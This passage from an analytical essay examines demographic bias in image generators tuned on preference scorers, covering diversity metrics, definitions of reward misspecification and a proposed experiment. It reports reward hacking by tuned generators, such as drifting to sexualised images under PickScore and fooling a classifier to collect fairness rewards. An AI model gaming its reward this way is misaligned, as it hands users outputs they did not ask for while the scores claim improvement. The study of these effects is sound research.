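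The same algorithm can thus diversify colours or groups of people. In that respect, a demographic skew in the output resembles a loss of variety, except that someone has to name the groups in advance. A biased scorer is a separate problem, because the set objective doesn't correct the scores that a developer uses for filtering or for choosing among finished images.

### Varied pictures of similar people

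A general measure of variety may miss a demographic skew. Suppose the squared distance between two images is the sum of two parts. One comes from the background and pose and averages 0.40. The other is 0.10 if the people belong to different groups and zero otherwise. Cai and colleagues measure ethnic balance with Simpson's diversity index, the chance that two randomly chosen outputs show different groups. For the 60:40 generator this chance is 48%, so the average squared distance is 0.40 + 0.48 × 0.10 = 0.448.

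Now suppose tuning moves the shares to 92:8 but also makes the backgrounds more varied, which raises their contribution to the average squared distance to 0.46. The chance that two pictures show different groups drops to 15%, yet the total distance rises to 0.475. A developer who watched only the distance would report a 6% gain in variety. A reward based on DreamSim distances could produce this result, because varying the backgrounds may increase the reward more easily than varying the people.

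Counting groups has the opposite weakness. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, measure demographic balance with normalised entropy:

$$h=-\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of category $c$ among $C$ categories. The measure is 1 for equal shares and 0 if only one category appears. They chose entropy partly because it penalises collapse, but it only detects collapse onto one category. For example, a generator that alternated between the same two portraits, one of a man and one of a woman, would get a perfect gender score.

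Their index also calculates the entropy of gender, age and race separately before combining them. A set of images with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of people from each race would get the maximum score on those two attributes, even if every Black person were a man and every Asian person a woman. Onoda and colleagues avoid this by also treating combinations of race and gender as groups.

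Pooling pictures from different prompts can hide stereotypes in the same way. If "a nurse" always gives a woman and "a pilot" always gives a man, the pooled shares of women and men are equal. Chen and colleagues therefore measure each prompt separately. They compare a neutral prompt with nine that include a loaded word, such as "aggressive" or "professional", and their index uses a near-worst result among the nine. Most of the eight generators they tested looked fair by default, but bias emerged with particular words.

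So an evaluation needs both distances and counts for the same prompts. Measuring distances within each group would also help, because a change in who appears would not be mistaken for a change in variety.

### Is a demographic skew itself reward hacking?

Demographic bias can be seen as reward hacking if scorers are meant to measure image quality. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe scorers as proxies for quality and ask how far they diverge from "this implicit specification". If two portraits are equally good, the true objective ranks them equally, and a scorer that ranks one higher is wrong. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference. In the 60:40 example, tuning raises the average score by 0.03 without improving the pictures. This counts as reward hacking under the usual loose definition, in which the score rises while quality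 stays the same or falls.

Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising the score must lower the expected true reward. The move from 60% to 92% doesn't meet this definition if the true objective rates pictures one at a time and treats both groups alike, because the average true reward stays the same. It does if the objective also rewards a mix of people. A demographic shift can also lower the true reward for a single picture, as when someone asks a tool to sharpen a portrait and gets back a different person.

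"Neutrality" therefore has two meanings in this dispute. A developer may want the scorer to give equally good pictures equal scores, or may want the model's output to show groups in chosen proportions. A base model with a 60:40 split is objectionable only in the second sense, and reward hacking can't be the cause because no tuning has taken place yet.

A demographic bias can also lower image quality. If pictures of group A get a bonus of 0.1, one whose true quality is 0.80 scores 0.90 and beats a picture of group B whose true quality is 0.85. The tuned generator may still be better than the base model, but it is worse than one tuned on an unbiased scorer.

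One argument against calling the skew hacking is that preference scorers learn to predict people's choices. If raters pick group A 52.5% of the time when the pictures are equally well made, a score gap of 0.1 is the correct prediction, and the scorer has made no error for the generator to exploit. The usual tests for hacking would find nothing wrong, because new raters from the same population would slightly prefer the tuned generator's pictures, and a held-out scorer trained on their choices would score those pictures slightly higher. The usual repairs, such as using a larger scorer with more data, would leave the skew in place because they would reproduce the gap more precisely.

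Even then, the raters' preference was only slightly stronger than chance, and the objective turned it into a 92% share that nearly excluded everyone else. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe scorers as "inherently non-neutral value functions", which fits this view better than it fits the idea that a scorer is a faulty measure of quality.

That defence depends on whose preferences count. Wang and colleagues point out that preference training reduces varied, context-dependent values to a single number. The choices in HPSv2's data came from 57 contractors, while a generator may serve millions of people. A scorer can predict its raters' choices perfectly and still misrepresent what the generator's users prefer. If the developer meant to serve those users, the scorer is misspecified.

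The known biases also have different sources. Raters share the bias towards attractive faces, so the scorers probably copy a real preference. The occupational gaps look more like an error, because they could come from how often web captions pair a job with men or women, even if no rater prefers a male pilot. Xu suggests that a preference for unaltered images may also indirectly reward appearances that were common in the training data and penalise rare ones. The scorer would then treat unfamiliar features as low quality, even though nobody had expressed a preference against people who have them.

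The sexualised pictures produced by models trained on PickScore are reward hacking by almost any definition. Even if the users behind PickScore's data often chose explicit images for sexual prompts, that doesn't mean someone who asks for a person riding a bike wants one. The score rises while the picture fits the request less well. The same pictures show a demographic bias, because the change affected women far more than men. A single exploit can therefore belong in two columns of the comparison table, and fixing it for the average user may leave one group worse off.

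Fairness rewards can suffer from hacking too. In Fair-GRPO, the training method in *HoloFair*, an image earns more if its group is rare among the $N$ images made from the same prompt:

$$r=\log\frac{N-N_k+\epsilon}{N_k+\epsilon}$$

$N_k$ is the number of images in category $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If 22 of 24 images show men and 2 show women, each image of a woman gets a reward of about 2.4 and each image of a man gets about −2.4. Because a classifier assigns these labels, a generator could get the reward for images that the classifier labels as women but people would not. Chen and colleagues examine this kind of hacking and propose ways to limit it.

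### An experiment that would separate the causes

Most existing evidence changes one factor at a time or several at once. A crossed experiment would tune copies of the same generator on a biased and a corrected version of the same scorer, each with weak and strong optimisation. For every copy, researchers would measure image quality, variety and the people shown. For the 60:40 example, the formula predicts these shares for group A:

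| Scorer | Weak optimisation ($\beta=0.5$) | Strong optimisation ($\beta=0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| Biased by 0.1 | 65% | 92% |
| Corrected | 60% | 60% |

A difference between the rows would be the effect of the scorer's bias. If variety within each group fell about equally in both rows as optimisation became stronger, the objective would probably be the cause. If people's ratings of the pictures also fell in both rows, the two scorers would share an error unrelated to the bias. If ratings fell only with the corrected scorer, that would suggest the correction had created a new loophole.

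The corrected row might not stay at 60%. If training only amplifies chance imbalances, some runs will drift towards group A and others towards group B. If every run collapses completely and the scorer has no systematic preference, about six runs in ten should end with group A, and the average over many runs should stay near 60%. A biased scorer would move that average. One run per condition couldn't distinguish chance drift from a biased scorer, so the experiment needs many runs.

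The two scorers would need the same overall spread of scores, because stretching the scores has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. Using prompts for which the base model produces different group shares would help separate its skew from the effects of tuning. The people who judge quality should not be the raters who supplied the scorer's data, and the classifier that counts groups should not be used in training.

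No published study appears to have run this experiment in full. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared several scorers and reversed the direction of the search, but they optimised seeds instead of training a generator and had no corrected scorer. Mannering and colleagues corrected scores for attractiveness and tested the result on finished pictures. Onoda and colleagues measured quality and demographics on the same tuned models, but they changed the objective rather than the bias of a preference scorer.

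Cai and colleagues came closest. They tuned one video generator on a scorer built to favour men and another on a scorer built to favour women, and the outputs moved in opposite directions. Their main comparison doesn't vary the strength of tuning or include a neutral scorer, but they suggest mixing the two sets of preference labels in different proportions to find the most balanced generator. An equal mixture would be a natural starting point for a neutral scorer, since it would come from the same pictures as the two biased ones.
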